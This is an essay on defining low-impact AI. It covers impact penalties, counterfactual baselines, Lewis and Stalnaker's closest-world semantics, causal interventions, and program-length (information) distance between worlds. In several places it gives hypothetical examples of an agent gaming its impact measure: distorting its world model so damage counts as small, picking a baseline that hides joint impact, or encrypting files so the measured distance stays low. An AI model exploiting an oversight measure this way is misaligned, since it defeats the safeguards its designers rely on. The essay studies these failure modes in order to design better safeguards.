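# Can simplicity define the default world for low-impact AI? Description length, counterfactual baselines and blame

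## What a low-impact agent is compared with

A low-impact agent is an AI system that does its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. AI safety researchers proposed the idea because people who give a powerful system a goal rarely manage to write down everything it should leave alone. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) pointed out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a system could meet the goal of filtering spam by shutting down the internet, or the goal of curing a woman's cancer by killing her and destroying all her cells. Designers can prohibit each disaster they think of, but the list of prohibitions has to grow as the system becomes more powerful. A low-impact agent would have a general reason to avoid disruption, including the kinds nobody listed.

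Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of an agent whose task is to paint all cars pink. The agent could use ordinary paint, or it could release self-replicating nanomachines that paint every car and then go on replicating. A low-impact agent should choose the paint, because the nanomachines would move far more of the world away from how it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe the world without the agent, so designers have to specify that world and a way to measure how far the actual world has moved from it. One candidate for both tasks is simplicity, measured by the length of computer programs.

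### The penalty and its scale

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task (say, the fraction of cars that are pink), R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets how many points of task score offset one unit of impact. The term μR is the impact penalty.

They wanted u to have an upper bound, with scores near the bound fairly easy to reach, and R to have none. Suppose u simply counted pink cars. For a given μ, an agent might then do well by turning whole planets into car factories, because the extra cars could pay for the damage. With u capped at 1 this stops working. Doing nothing scores zero on both terms, so the agent can never gain from a plan whose R exceeds 1/μ. At μ = 0.01, the ceiling is 100 units of impact. (An unbounded R needs some care of its own. Arbital describes a proposed penalty whose denominator could come very close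 to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on shrinking tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.)

The agent does nothing if μ is too high and behaves almost as if it had no penalty if μ is too low. There may be no good value in between, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose painting by hand scores u = 0.9 with R = 2, and the nanomachines reach u = 1. If R for the nanomachines is 1,000, hand painting is the best plan for every μ between about 0.0001 and 0.45, a wide range. But if R for the nanomachines is only 2.2, perhaps because R mostly counts repainted surfaces, hand painting is never the best plan. As the designers lower μ past roughly 0.45, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to using nanomachines.

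Armstrong and Levinstein worried about this kind of jump. A designer might lower μ through a million harmless steps and then skip the safe range with the next one. They also doubted that a safe range always exists, since the mere news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the later development of AI. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, added that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people do not.

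The more recent *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed scale with one calibrated online, during operation, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This may well help with μ, but it would not help in the second version of the pink-car example, where every μ fails because R is wrong.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that is not operating. Several reactions make the product, and the system has a reason to pick the one with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release a larger mass of harmless oxygen. A large weight on the penalty would make the system shut the plant down, while a small one would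 leave the risk of toxic waste.

### The default world and the distance from it

Naiff and Goel divide the problem of defining R into three parts. The agent needs a baseline, or "default world", to compare the actual world with. It needs an impact measure, more specifically called a deviation measure, for how far the actual world is from that baseline. It also needs a world model to predict what its actions will lead to. The world model is especially important because the agent uses it to work out both the default world and the distance from it. An agent that distorts its model can therefore count its impact as low while doing a great deal of damage.

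The chemical plant example has an unobjectionable baseline, the idle plant, but a bad deviation measure. In other cases the baseline is the problem. Arbital describes one that Stuart Armstrong noticed, in which two AI systems share a task and each is ready to take over if the other stops. Each system compares the actual world with the world in which it does nothing, finds that the other would have done the same work, and concludes that it has almost no impact, though together they may have an enormous one. A better deviation measure would not help here, because each system uses the wrong baseline.

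Possible baselines include the world's starting state and various versions of the agent doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on, but many worlds fit that description. *Distance Functions are Hard*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky, illustrates the problem with the claim that if Abraham Lincoln had not been assassinated, he would not have been impeached. The claim leaves open whether he survived his wounds, Booth missed, or someone discovered the plot the day before. Similarly, the AI might have stayed off because a fuse blew, in which case the operators would probably replace it and try again within the hour. They might also have lost their nerve and hired human painters, or perhaps nobody ever wanted pink cars. If the AI paints the cars pink, the result differs little from the world with human painters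 but a lot from the world where nobody wanted pink cars.

A measure of similarity might serve two purposes. One is to choose the default world from all the worlds in which the agent is off, much as some philosophers judge a counterfactual by looking at the closest worlds where its "if" part holds. The other is to measure how far the actual world is from a default world that somebody has already chosen. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues note that designers can choose the default world and the measure of distance separately.

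The default world could be the agent-free world with the shortest description, and the distance between two worlds could be the length of the program that turns one into the other. These two uses of simplicity need separate tests, because a rule that picks a sensible default world might still measure distances badly, or vice versa. *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2022) proposes a program-length metric between possible worlds as an account of counterfactuals in general. No published impact penalty seems to use such a metric to choose its baseline.

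Impact penalties, counterfactual oversight and blame all use a default world. An impact penalty lowers a plan's score according to how far the plan would take the world from the default. Counterfactual oversight scores the AI by the judgement people would give in a situation the AI had not influenced. Blaming an agent for a harm usually means believing that things would have gone better without what the agent did.

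### Measuring simplicity by program length

To apply program length to worlds, one first writes each world down as a string of binary digits. Here are two strings of 32 digits:

```
01010101010101010101010101010101
01101000110101110010111000011011
```

A program for the first string can be an instruction to print "01" sixteen times. The second string has no pattern, so a program for it more or less has to contain the whole string. The difference hardly matters at 32 digits. At a million digits, the first program needs only a bigger number in it, while the second is about a million bits long.

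The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row. The program has to contain the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits, and a short fixed instruction. They also show that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants.

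Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the smallest number of bits a program needs to produce x if it can also read y. Let y be a million patternless digits and let x be the same digits with one of them flipped. K(x) is about a million. K(x|y) is only about 20 bits, enough to say which digit to flip, plus the fixed instruction. This is what makes program length look like a measure of change, since a small edit to a very complicated world has a short description. The measure depends on direction, however. Turning a million patternless digits into a million zeros takes a very short program, and turning the zeros back into those digits takes about a million bits. (A related quantity, information distance, deals with this by taking the larger of the two lengths.)

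All these lengths depend on the programming language or, in the usual terminology, on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Translation limits this dependence. Any Java program will run in LISP if a compiler comes before it, so a string's complexity in LISP exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the compiler. This fixed amount matters less as strings get longer, but it can matter a great deal for a particular string. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that the difference between two machines' values for a given string "can be literally anything". Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter add in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that even the most complex string has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. A practical obstacle is that no program can compute K(x) for every x, although file compressors such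 as gzip give usable upper estimates.

The Solomonoff prior gives each hypothesis a probability that halves with every extra bit in its program. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than its rival's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability.

### Whether simplicity avoids the question of values

The case for simplicity starts from how hard it would be for a designer to list the features of the world that matter and penalise changes to them. Arbital calls the question of which features matter value-laden and "high in algorithmic complexity", meaning that even the shortest full statement of the answer would be very long. The hope behind low impact is that "have fewer side effects" has a much simpler core. Program length looks like a good candidate for that core because its definition mentions nothing that people care about. Lindner and colleagues argue that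 the main existing deviation measures, by contrast, still need someone to specify a notion of value.

Program length would also still work after a change of world model. An agent may begin with a model made of atoms and later move to one made of quarks or quantum fields. A penalty on the movement of atoms would then drop to zero, while a cruder penalty on any causal influence would reach its maximum for every action and so give the agent no guidance. Arbital's entry describes a hypothetical measure of distance that works for all these models, and even for chess moves. K(x|y) nearly fits that description because it is defined for any two strings, and so for the states of any model that a computer can run. Designers can also fix the reference machine before the agent does anything. The definition of distance then contains no human opinion for the agent to manipulate, though the agent might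 still misdescribe the world it feeds into the definition.

People may also disagree less about impact than about values. Naiff and Goel remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was high-impact, whatever they thought of its merits.

Grue_Slinky's *Distance Functions are Hard* warns against turning a philosophical problem into a search for the right distance function. The post calls this a "wrong-way reduction" and lists low-impact agents among the places where people are tempted to do it. One of its examples is a failed attempt from 2018, when four or five researchers spent a couple of hours trying to define when two mathematical proofs use the same ideas. They tried counting two proofs as similar if a chain of small edits leads from one to the other, with a valid proof at every step. But if someone finds a completely different one-line proof of the same result,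 that line can be added to a long proof in one small edit, and the old proof can then be deleted bit by bit. The definition therefore counts the two proofs as similar even though they have nothing in common.

Grue_Slinky concludes in the post, with only medium confidence, that the distance one wants is probably "inherently value-laden", in which case defining it is as hard as specifying human values. After a commenter pointed out that face-recognition systems learn useful distances from data, Grue_Slinky narrowed the claim to say that fully specified distance functions are hard to define. The narrower claim still covers program length, which is fully specified.

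Another commenter doubted that distances have to contain values. This commenter imagined one very capable AI for each possible utility function, or way of scoring outcomes, and argued that almost all of these AIs could use the same metric in their thinking and lose almost nothing, although they could never agree on a utility function. If the metric biased their thinking, each AI could correct for it. One reader objected that "almost all" already assumes some weighting over utility functions. This reader thought the claim was probably true under Solomonoff's weighting, but that such a weighting is itself a set of values, however abstract. Another reader thought that different distances, such as flight distance and travel time, suit different purposes, and that nobody has to name a single best one.

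The shared-metric reply seems right about reasoning, but it does not apply to penalties. An AI that reasons with a distorted metric can allow for the distortion, but one that maximises u − μR cannot, because the metric is part of its objective. In the chemical plant example, everyone can agree on how to weigh the waste, whatever their values, but its weight is still the wrong thing to penalise.

Values can also re-enter program length through the choice of reference machine. Designers who care about human survival could pick a language that gives short descriptions to worlds where people live and long ones to the rest, and the definition of K(x) allows this. Rathmanner and Hutter respond by accepting only "natural" machines, those without extreme biases, but someone still has to decide which biases are extreme.

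## Closest possible worlds in Lewis and Stalnaker

A sentence such as "if nobody had switched the agent on, the cars would still be grey" describes the default world of a low-impact agent. Philosophers call such sentences counterfactuals, and call the "if" part the antecedent and the rest the consequent. Counterfactuals are hard to analyse because they leave so much unstated. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of an ordinary dry match, though the match would need oxygen to light, which the sentence doesn't mention. Anyone who accepts the sentence keeps the fact that oxygen was present and drops the fact that the match stayed unlit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 and found no rule for which facts to keep that didn't itself rely on counterfactuals.

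Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis replied with closest-world semantics. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the worlds most similar to ours where its antecedent holds. Worlds with oxygen in the room are more like ours than worlds without it, so the match lights in the closest worlds.

### The two definitions

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, used a selection function, f, which takes an antecedent A and a starting world α and picks out one world, f(A, α). The definition is:

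"If A, then B" is true in α if B is true in f(A, α), and false in α if B is false in f(A, α).

Stalnaker put four conditions on f. A must be true in the selected world. f may select the "absurd world", where everything is true, only if A is impossible. If A is already true in α, f selects α itself. Finally, if B is true in the world selected for B′, and B′ is true in the world selected for B, the two selections must be the same world. The last two conditions make the selections behave like one ranking of worlds by closeness to α. But many functions meet all four conditions, and Stalnaker left the choice among them as a "pragmatic problem", which a designer who needs a baseline has to solve.

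Lewis published a rival definition in 1973 and restated it in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979). Under this definition, the counterfactual "if A, then C" is true if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. If A is true in no possible world, the counterfactual is automatically true. The definition does not refer to "the closest world" because Lewis denied that there is always exactly one.

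Suppose a fair coin stays in someone's pocket, and we ask how it would have landed if somebody had tossed it. Stalnaker's function selects a single world where somebody tosses the coin. It lands either heads or tails there, so either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true. Lewis allowed ties, and if a heads-world and a tails-world tie for closest, both sentences are false.

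The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an argument for Stalnaker's assumption of uniqueness, which says that no two worlds tie for closest. Most people give a 50% probability to the claim that an unflipped coin would have landed heads if flipped, and the same to the claim that it would have landed tails. The two claims can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true must be 100%, which is hard to explain if both are false. An example that favors Lewis involves the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It doesn't seem true that Bizet would have been Italian if they had been compatriots, or that Verdi would have been French. Stalnaker answered that similarity is vague. Each way of making it precise picks out a single closest world, but nothing settles which way is right.

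Lewis's and Stalnaker's views are nearly equivalent for a designer who needs a default world, because neither gives a reason to pick the heads world over the tails world. The designer could keep both worlds and give each a weight of one half.

Lewis also rejected the limit assumption, which is that the worlds where A holds never get closer and closer without end. His example was a printed line one inch long. If we suppose the line had been longer, there is no closest world, because for any world where it is longer there is a closer one where the excess is smaller. Stalnaker replied that in most contexts such tiny differences don't count. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger used the example against Lewis. On his view, if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than 1½ inches, shorter than 1⅓, and so on for every length over an inch, which leaves no length for it to have.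 Designers can probably ignore this dispute, because the limit assumption always holds when there are finitely many worlds, as in any model that fits in a computer's memory, and when distance is counted in whole bits. Ties can still occur in both cases.

### Nixon and the button

In 1973 Lewis meant similarity in the everyday sense. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with an example about nuclear war, and the argument has four premises:

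1. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war.
2. In the actual world there is never a nuclear war.
3. For any world where Nixon presses the button and war follows, there is a world more like ours where he presses it and some small fault stops the missiles.
4. On Lewis's definition, the sentence in premise 1 is true only if some world with the button pressed and a war is closer than every world with the button pressed and no war.

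From premises 3 and 4 it follows that the sentence is false, which contradicts premise 1. (Premise 2 is what makes premise 3 plausible.)

The same argument would ruin an impact penalty, because nearly anything the agent does would have little measured impact against a baseline chosen for its overall resemblance to the actual world. If the agent has painted every car pink, then among the worlds where nobody switched it on, the one most like ours is a world where the cars turned pink anyway, perhaps through a sudden craze among their owners. Measured against that world, the agent's impact is close to zero. The same would be true if the agent had used self-replicating nanomachines, provided that the baseline contained a similar swarm from some other source.

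Lewis accepted premise 1, on the assumption that the button and the missiles work. He rejected premise 3, because a world that looks more like ours need not be closer in the sense that counterfactuals require. In his view one should start from counterfactuals whose truth is clear and work out which kind of similarity would make them true. He assumed deterministic laws, under which two law-abiding worlds that differ at any time differ at every time. He also used "miracle" for an event that breaks the laws of the actual world. He then compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

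| World | What happens | Miracles | Exact match with actual history |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and the missiles launch | One small | Everything until just before the press |
| No miracle | Nixon presses the button and every event obeys the laws | None | None, even in the remote past |
| Failed signal | The extra neurons fire, he presses the button, and the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small | Everything until just before the press |
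| Cover-up | The signal vanishes, and so does every trace of the press | One small, one enormous | Everything except a short period around the press |

The failed-signal world never exactly matches actual history again, because it still contains traces of what Nixon did. His fingerprints are on the button, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warm and there is less gin in his bottle. The cover-up world does match actual history again, but it needs a separate miracle for each kind of trace.

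Lewis concluded that four things determine closeness, in decreasing order of importance:

1. avoiding big, widespread and varied miracles;
2. making the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible;
3. avoiding even small, local miracles;
4. approximate similarity, which has little or no weight.

The first item eliminates the cover-up world, and the second eliminates the no-miracle world. The war world and the failed-signal world tie on both items because they match actual history exactly up to the same moment and never again. The third item then eliminates the failed-signal world, which needs a second miracle. That world strongly resembles our peaceful one, but this resemblance falls under the fourth item, which can't change the result. The war world is therefore closest, and Fine's counterfactual is true.

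This ranking also helps with the pink cars. A craze that reproduced the agent's work would need an extra miracle or an earlier break with actual history, and it would add only approximate similarity. A world where nobody ever wanted pink cars is also more distant, because its history has to differ from ours for years before the AI's activation. The ranking works less well for choosing between a blown fuse and an operator who loses his nerve. The fuse can blow at the last moment, which preserves slightly more of actual history, so the fuse world should be closer. But once the fuse was replaced, the AI would run and the default world would have pink cars by the evening. Armstrong and Levinstein's antecedent prevents this by specifying that nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. The closest world may then be one with a long run of inexplicably blown fuses, unless such a run counts as a widespread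 miracle.

### Objections and replies

Lewis fitted his ranking of possible worlds to counterfactuals that people already accept. He regarded this as the right method, but G. Lee Bowie objected that such a complicated ranking has no independent justification. The objection has more force for an impact penalty than for a theory of language, because a designer needs the ranking most in unfamiliar cases, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

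It also gets some familiar cases wrong. In an example from Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin comes up heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. This requires the coin to land the same way in the world where you bet. But the toss comes after the two worlds diverge, so the matching result is only an approximate similarity, which is supposed to count for little or nothing. Lewis mentioned the case and admitted he didn't know why different examples came out differently. For a baseline, too, the coin should land the same way in both worlds. If the default world had fresh results for every coin toss, the agent would be penalized for differences it had nothing to do with.

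Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, disputed the claim that only an enormous miracle can bring a world back to actual history. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Elga takes the state of the world at 8:05, shifts a few molecules in the pan, and runs the laws of physics backwards. Without the shift, vibrations in the pan and the air would converge on the egg, pull it together and throw it back up into its shell. That takes such precise coordination that even this small shift prevents it, and in the backward run the egg instead sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots.

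Played forwards, a puddle of rotten slime in this world slowly turns into a fresh fried egg. Gretta never cracks an egg, although she remembers doing so and her neighbour has a videotape that appears to show it. After a small miracle at 8:05, everything matches the actual world exactly and for ever. Lewis had assumed that a miracle would have to produce all these false traces at once. In Elga's world they have been forming for a long time, through particle motions that look coordinated but break no law.

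The world where Gretta puts the egg back in the fridge also needs one small miracle, and it matches the actual past instead of the actual future, so Lewis's ranking gives no reason to prefer it. Elga argued that many other irreversible processes, such as glass shattering or milk mixing into coffee, are just as sensitive. A similar world without the AI might match ours exactly once the AI finished its work, in which case a penalty on later differences would be zero.

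A defender could add a heavy cost for conspiracies like the one that un-rots the egg. This seems a reasonable repair, but it brings entropy into the ranking, and Lewis had written that he didn't know how entropy was connected with the asymmetries he was explaining. A simpler repair is to build in the direction of time. Lewis himself described an analysis that does so. The counterfactual world matches the actual one until shortly before the antecedent. It changes no more than necessary during a brief transition, and afterwards it follows the actual laws. (The transition is there so that, for example, a match lying a foot from the striking surface has time to reach it.)

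Lewis gave two reasons for rejecting this analysis as a general theory. It doesn't cover sentences such as "if kangaroos had no tails", which concern no particular time, and it rules out backward causation by definition. Neither reason matters much for a baseline, because its antecedent concerns one machine and usually one date, and designers don't need to explain why causes come before effects.

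In 2010, Michael Morreau objected to any attempt to combine several respects of similarity into one ranking. Morreau adapted Arrow's theorem, which shows that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions, including that no single voter always gets their way. If we treat each respect of similarity as a voter that ranks worlds, no rule for combining those rankings into overall similarity can meet the corresponding conditions. In a passage that Corrêa and de Oliveira quote, Morreau concludes that we "cannot add up similarities or weigh them against differences."

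Lewis's ranking may escape Arrow's theorem because its criterion about big miracles is something like a dictator. If two worlds differ in their big miracles, no amount of similarity elsewhere can change the result. But the same problem returns within that criterion, since someone has to decide whether a large miracle in one place is worse than a smaller one spread over a continent. The theorem also assumes that the voters supply only rankings, with no common scale. Part of the appeal of Corrêa and de Oliveira's program-length metric is that measuring every difference in bits would provide such a scale, though it may not be a sensible one.

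Alan Hájek objects that similarity has no place in science and that chance undermines most ordinary counterfactuals anyway. According to quantum mechanics, a dropped plate has a minute chance of not falling to the floor. Hájek argues that if the plate might not have fallen, then it is false that it would have fallen, however much the worlds where it falls resemble ours.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several answers. Karen Lewis holds that everyday conversation leaves out such remote possibilities. Critics reply that she must either reject the chance given by physics or deny that a chance of something means it might happen. H. Orri Stefánsson holds that the chance affects only whether we can know the counterfactual, which may still be true. Alexander Kocurek treats most such counterfactuals as unsettled, neither definitely true nor definitely false. Hannes Leitgeb counts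 a counterfactual as true if the chance of its consequent is high enough, but this means two counterfactuals can each be true while their combination isn't.

An impact penalty can avoid much of this dispute by using the chances themselves, so we don't have to settle whether the plate *would* have fallen. The default would then be a set of worlds, each with a probability, and the penalty could use the average distance from them.

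### Interventions and backtracking

Judea Pearl's approach to counterfactuals replaces similarity with a causal model. The model has a set of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, one makes an intervention, which means deleting that variable's equation, setting its value by hand and recalculating everything downstream. All other equations and the values of variables that are not downstream stay the same.

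A model of Fine's example needs only a few variables. Nixon's decision determines whether he presses the button, a signal reaches the missiles if he presses it and the wire is intact, and war follows if the signal arrives. An intervention ignores the decision and sets the button to "pressed". The wire isn't downstream of the button, so it stays intact, the signal arrives and there is a war. Cutting the link from the decision to the button corresponds to Lewis's small miracle, and the intervention doesn't add a second miracle to stop the missiles. The same method gives the right answer for Morgenbesser's coin. Placing a bet doesn't affect the toss, so if you had bet on heads, the coin would still have landed heads and you would have won.

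Psychologists have a version of this that is even closer to a low-impact baseline. The tutorial *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a model of how people judge whether one ball caused another to go through a gate. The model reruns a simulation of the collision without the first ball. If the second ball would have missed the gate, the first ball counts as a cause.

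David Galles and Judea Pearl argued in 1998 that, for models without causal loops, interventions obey the same logic as Lewis's counterfactuals. Joseph Halpern later confirmed that such models correspond to a special class of Lewis's structures. He also showed that the argument doesn't extend to all models with loops, even when their equations always have exactly one solution. Even where the two approaches share a logic, they can give different answers in particular cases, as Morgenbesser's coin shows.

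The main drawback of interventions is that the builder has to supply the model, deciding which variables to include and what depends on what. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's equations can be understood without relying on counterfactuals. If they can't, Goodman's problem would return. Most versions also handle only simple antecedents like "the power switch is off", which give a variable to set, and not ones like "nobody ever builds a system like this".

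Backtracking changes the past instead. In Lewis's example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel. If he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thought both lines of reasoning were legitimate in the right context, but that people normally leave the past alone. In 2023, Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers formalized backtracking by keeping every equation of a causal model and changing the background conditions that feed into it.

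Backtracking makes a poor baseline, though it may be useful for explaining why something happened. The equations describing the company that built the agent might imply that the agent would have stayed off only if nobody had wanted pink cars. The agent would then be penalized for differences that began years before it existed.

### Four tests for a baseline

Lewis's time-directed analysis gives three tests for any similarity measure used to choose a default world, and the disputes over ties and vagueness give a fourth.

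1. It should keep the past. The default world should match actual history until shortly before the time of the antecedent. Backtracking fails this test, and so does any measure that selects Elga's world of the un-rotting egg.
2. It should keep the laws. After the brief transition, events should follow the actual laws of nature, with no second miracle to stop the missiles or paint the cars.
3. It should let consequences follow. The default world should get no credit for resembling the actual world in ways that depended on the agent. Coin tosses and other events that the agent didn't affect should turn out as they actually did.
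4. It should give a definite answer. One world is enough, and so is a set of worlds with stated probabilities, such as an even split between heads and tails for the untossed coin.

Lewis wouldn't have wanted to impose the fourth test on counterfactuals in general. He thought that, depending on the conversation, it could be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in Korea, or that he would have used catapults. An agent that subtracts μR from its score has no conversation to determine which answer is right. If its measure of similarity doesn't determine whether a fuse blew or the operators hired human painters, R has no definite value until somebody chooses between them.

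## Description length as a distance between worlds

Under Lewis's criteria, someone still has to weigh one large miracle against many small ones. Measuring program length in bits might settle such questions. In the 1990s, computer scientists developed a theory of distance based on program length, for uses such as pattern recognition. Corrêa and de Oliveira later applied a version of that theory to counterfactuals.

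### Information distance

The one-way length K(y|x) is a poor measure of distance because it depends on direction. If an impact penalty counted only the length of the program that turns the default world into the actual one, the agent would receive almost no penalty for destruction, since "blank every disk" is a short instruction however much was on the disks.

Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, a paper that first appeared in 1998, used the larger of the two lengths:

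E(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

Adding the two lengths would also remove the dependence on direction, but it can count the same information twice. Let x be 0110 and y be 1010. They differ in the first two places, so the instruction "flip the digits marked by 1100" turns x into y and y into x. For two unrelated random strings of a million digits, a single program of this kind, about a million bits long, works in both directions. E is then about a million, while the sum is about two million.

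Bennett and colleagues proved that every pair of strings has a two-way program whose length exceeds E by at most a term that grows with the logarithm of E. If one direction needs more information than the other, the longer program can contain everything in the shorter one. They also proved that E behaves like an ordinary distance, apart from a fixed error. Going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly by more than that error.

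E is also universal, in a specific sense. Take any other distance D with the usual properties of a distance, and add two conditions. One is that a computer can approximate D from above, with estimates that only fall as it discovers more similarities. The other limits how many strings can be close to any one string:

Σ 2^(−D(x, y)) < 1, where the sum runs over every y other than x

This allows fewer than 2^d strings within distance d of x, which excludes useless measures such as one that puts every pair of different strings at distance 1. For every D that meets these conditions, there is a constant c such that E(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + c for all x and y. So if any such measure makes two objects close, E makes them close too. *Information Distance* gives the example of a black-and-white photograph and its negative, which look alike but differ in every pixel. A short program can turn one into the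 other by inverting every pixel.

This universality may not suit an impact penalty. E is small whenever any short rule connects two worlds, whether or not people care about the rule. E also does not depend on how long the program takes to run. If an agent encrypted every file on Earth with one short key, E between the old and new worlds would be small, because the key and the encryption method are enough to convert either world into the other.

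E is an absolute number of bits, which causes trouble when objects differ in size. In 2004, Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, illustrated this with two related bacteria. *E. coli* has about 4.8 million base pairs of DNA and *H. influenzae* about 1.9 million. At two bits per base, *E. coli*'s extra DNA alone puts the two nearly 6 million bits apart. An unrelated bacterium as short as *H. influenzae* would be less than 4 million bits away from it, and so would count as the closer relative. Li and colleagues therefore divided E by the complexity of the more complicated string:

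NID(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

This normalized information distance runs from 0, for identical strings, to about 1, for strings with nothing in common. It is also universal, in the sense that it is at most slightly larger than any other normalized distance that a computer can approximate from above.

The normalized and absolute versions should rank candidate default worlds in nearly the same order, because the candidates are about equally complex and so the denominator hardly changes. The choice between versions matters more for measuring impact. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted R to have no upper limit, but the normalized distance stops at about 1. In a world with a complexity of 10^24 bits, a disaster that takes a billion bits to describe would have a normalized size of 10^−15.

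### Corrêa and de Oliveira's two functions

Corrêa and de Oliveira assume that a computer could in principle run the world. An environment is a program that contains the laws of physics, reads an agent's actions and outputs the next "world-state" as a string of bits. A state covers only what is causally relevant to the agent, so for a local event it can leave out Mars or the other side of the city. (That is reasonable for everyday counterfactuals. An impact penalty can't leave out the other side of the city, since side effects there are among the things it should catch.)

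Their first function compares the actual state x with a counterfactual state x′:

S(x|x′) = max{K(x|x′), K(x′|x)} / max{K(x), K(x′)}

This distance, S, is the normalized information distance, apart from a technical detail. The paper calls it a similarity function, although it is larger for states that are less alike. Each candidate state's probability is exp(−S) divided by the sum of exp(−S) over all the candidates. In the paper's example, three states at distances of about 0.82, 0.55 and 0.15 get probabilities of 23%, 31% and 46%.

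The second function should exclude worlds that look like ours but have different laws, such as a world where everything is the same except that the speaker is a wizard. For each state they look for the simplest environment that could have produced it, and give that environment the weight 2^(−K(w)), where w is its program. They call this weight SI. (The printed formula takes both a maximum and a sum over the same environments, but their explanation makes the single most probable one the likely meaning.) They then compare the two states by a ratio:

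ΔSI(x, x′) = SI(x) / SI(x′)

According to Corrêa and de Oliveira, this is close to 0 when the same environment produced both states.

Corrêa and de Oliveira use the two functions to answer several older problems, including one from Goodman. In elementary logic, an "if" sentence with a false antecedent is automatically true. For a piece of butter that was never heated, this makes both "if it had been heated to 150°, it would have melted" and "if it had been heated to 150°, it would not have melted" true. Corrêa and de Oliveira instead treat the truth of a counterfactual as a matter of degree, which falls with distance. A world where the heated butter melts keeps our laws of physics, so the first sentence is truer than the second.

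Another problem is Quine's question of whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults in Korea. They answer that Quine left out the starting point. If Caesar commanded there in 40 BC, a world with catapults is closer, because atomic weapons before gunpowder would require a very different history. If he commanded there between 2006 and 2009, a world with the bomb is closer. Goodman's match raises a different problem, because striking it lights it only under certain background conditions, such as oxygen in the room. A digitized state already records these conditions, so nobody has to list them in words.

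They also take a position between Lewis and Stalnaker. No program can compress the outcome of a fair coin toss, so they conclude that the heads world and the tails world are equally close, as Lewis thought. They agree with Stalnaker that worlds can't keep getting closer forever, and argue that random differences set the limit.

### Errors and repairs

The ratio is wrong as written. If one environment produced both states, SI(x) equals SI(x′) and the ratio is 1. A ratio near 0 means that producing the actual state requires a much more complicated environment than producing the counterfactual state. A difference of 20 bits, for example, gives a ratio of about one in a million. Read literally, the rule would favor worlds whose laws are far simpler than ours.

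Using the information distance between the two environment programs is a better fix than subtracting their lengths, because the distance is small only if one set of laws is a simple modification of the other. Subtraction would give 0 for identical environments, but it would also give 0 for different laws whose programs are equally long. This could happen with two values of the gravitational constant that have the same number of digits.

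Comparing single states has a deeper problem, which is that the shortest program for one moment needn't contain any laws of motion. A wizard who hasn't cast a spell yet looks like anyone else. Suppose the actual match is cold and unstruck. A state with a struck but cold match differs from this by a scratch, while a state with a burning match also has a flame, heat and smoke. S will tend to rank the cold match as closer, which would make "if I had struck it, it would have lit" false. Fine found the same mistake in the everyday notion of similarity. The second function can't reliably correct it, because a scratched, cold match is consistent with the laws (it may be damp). Corrêa and de Oliveira also give no rule for cases where the two functions disagree.

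Histories contain more of the needed information than single states. If a string records everything from before the match was struck until afterwards, a short program for it will contain general laws that produce each moment from the one before. A dry match that fails to light in plenty of oxygen is an exception to those laws, so the program needs extra bits to specify when and where it occurs. The method could use such strings, although Corrêa and de Oliveira's definitions and examples use single states.

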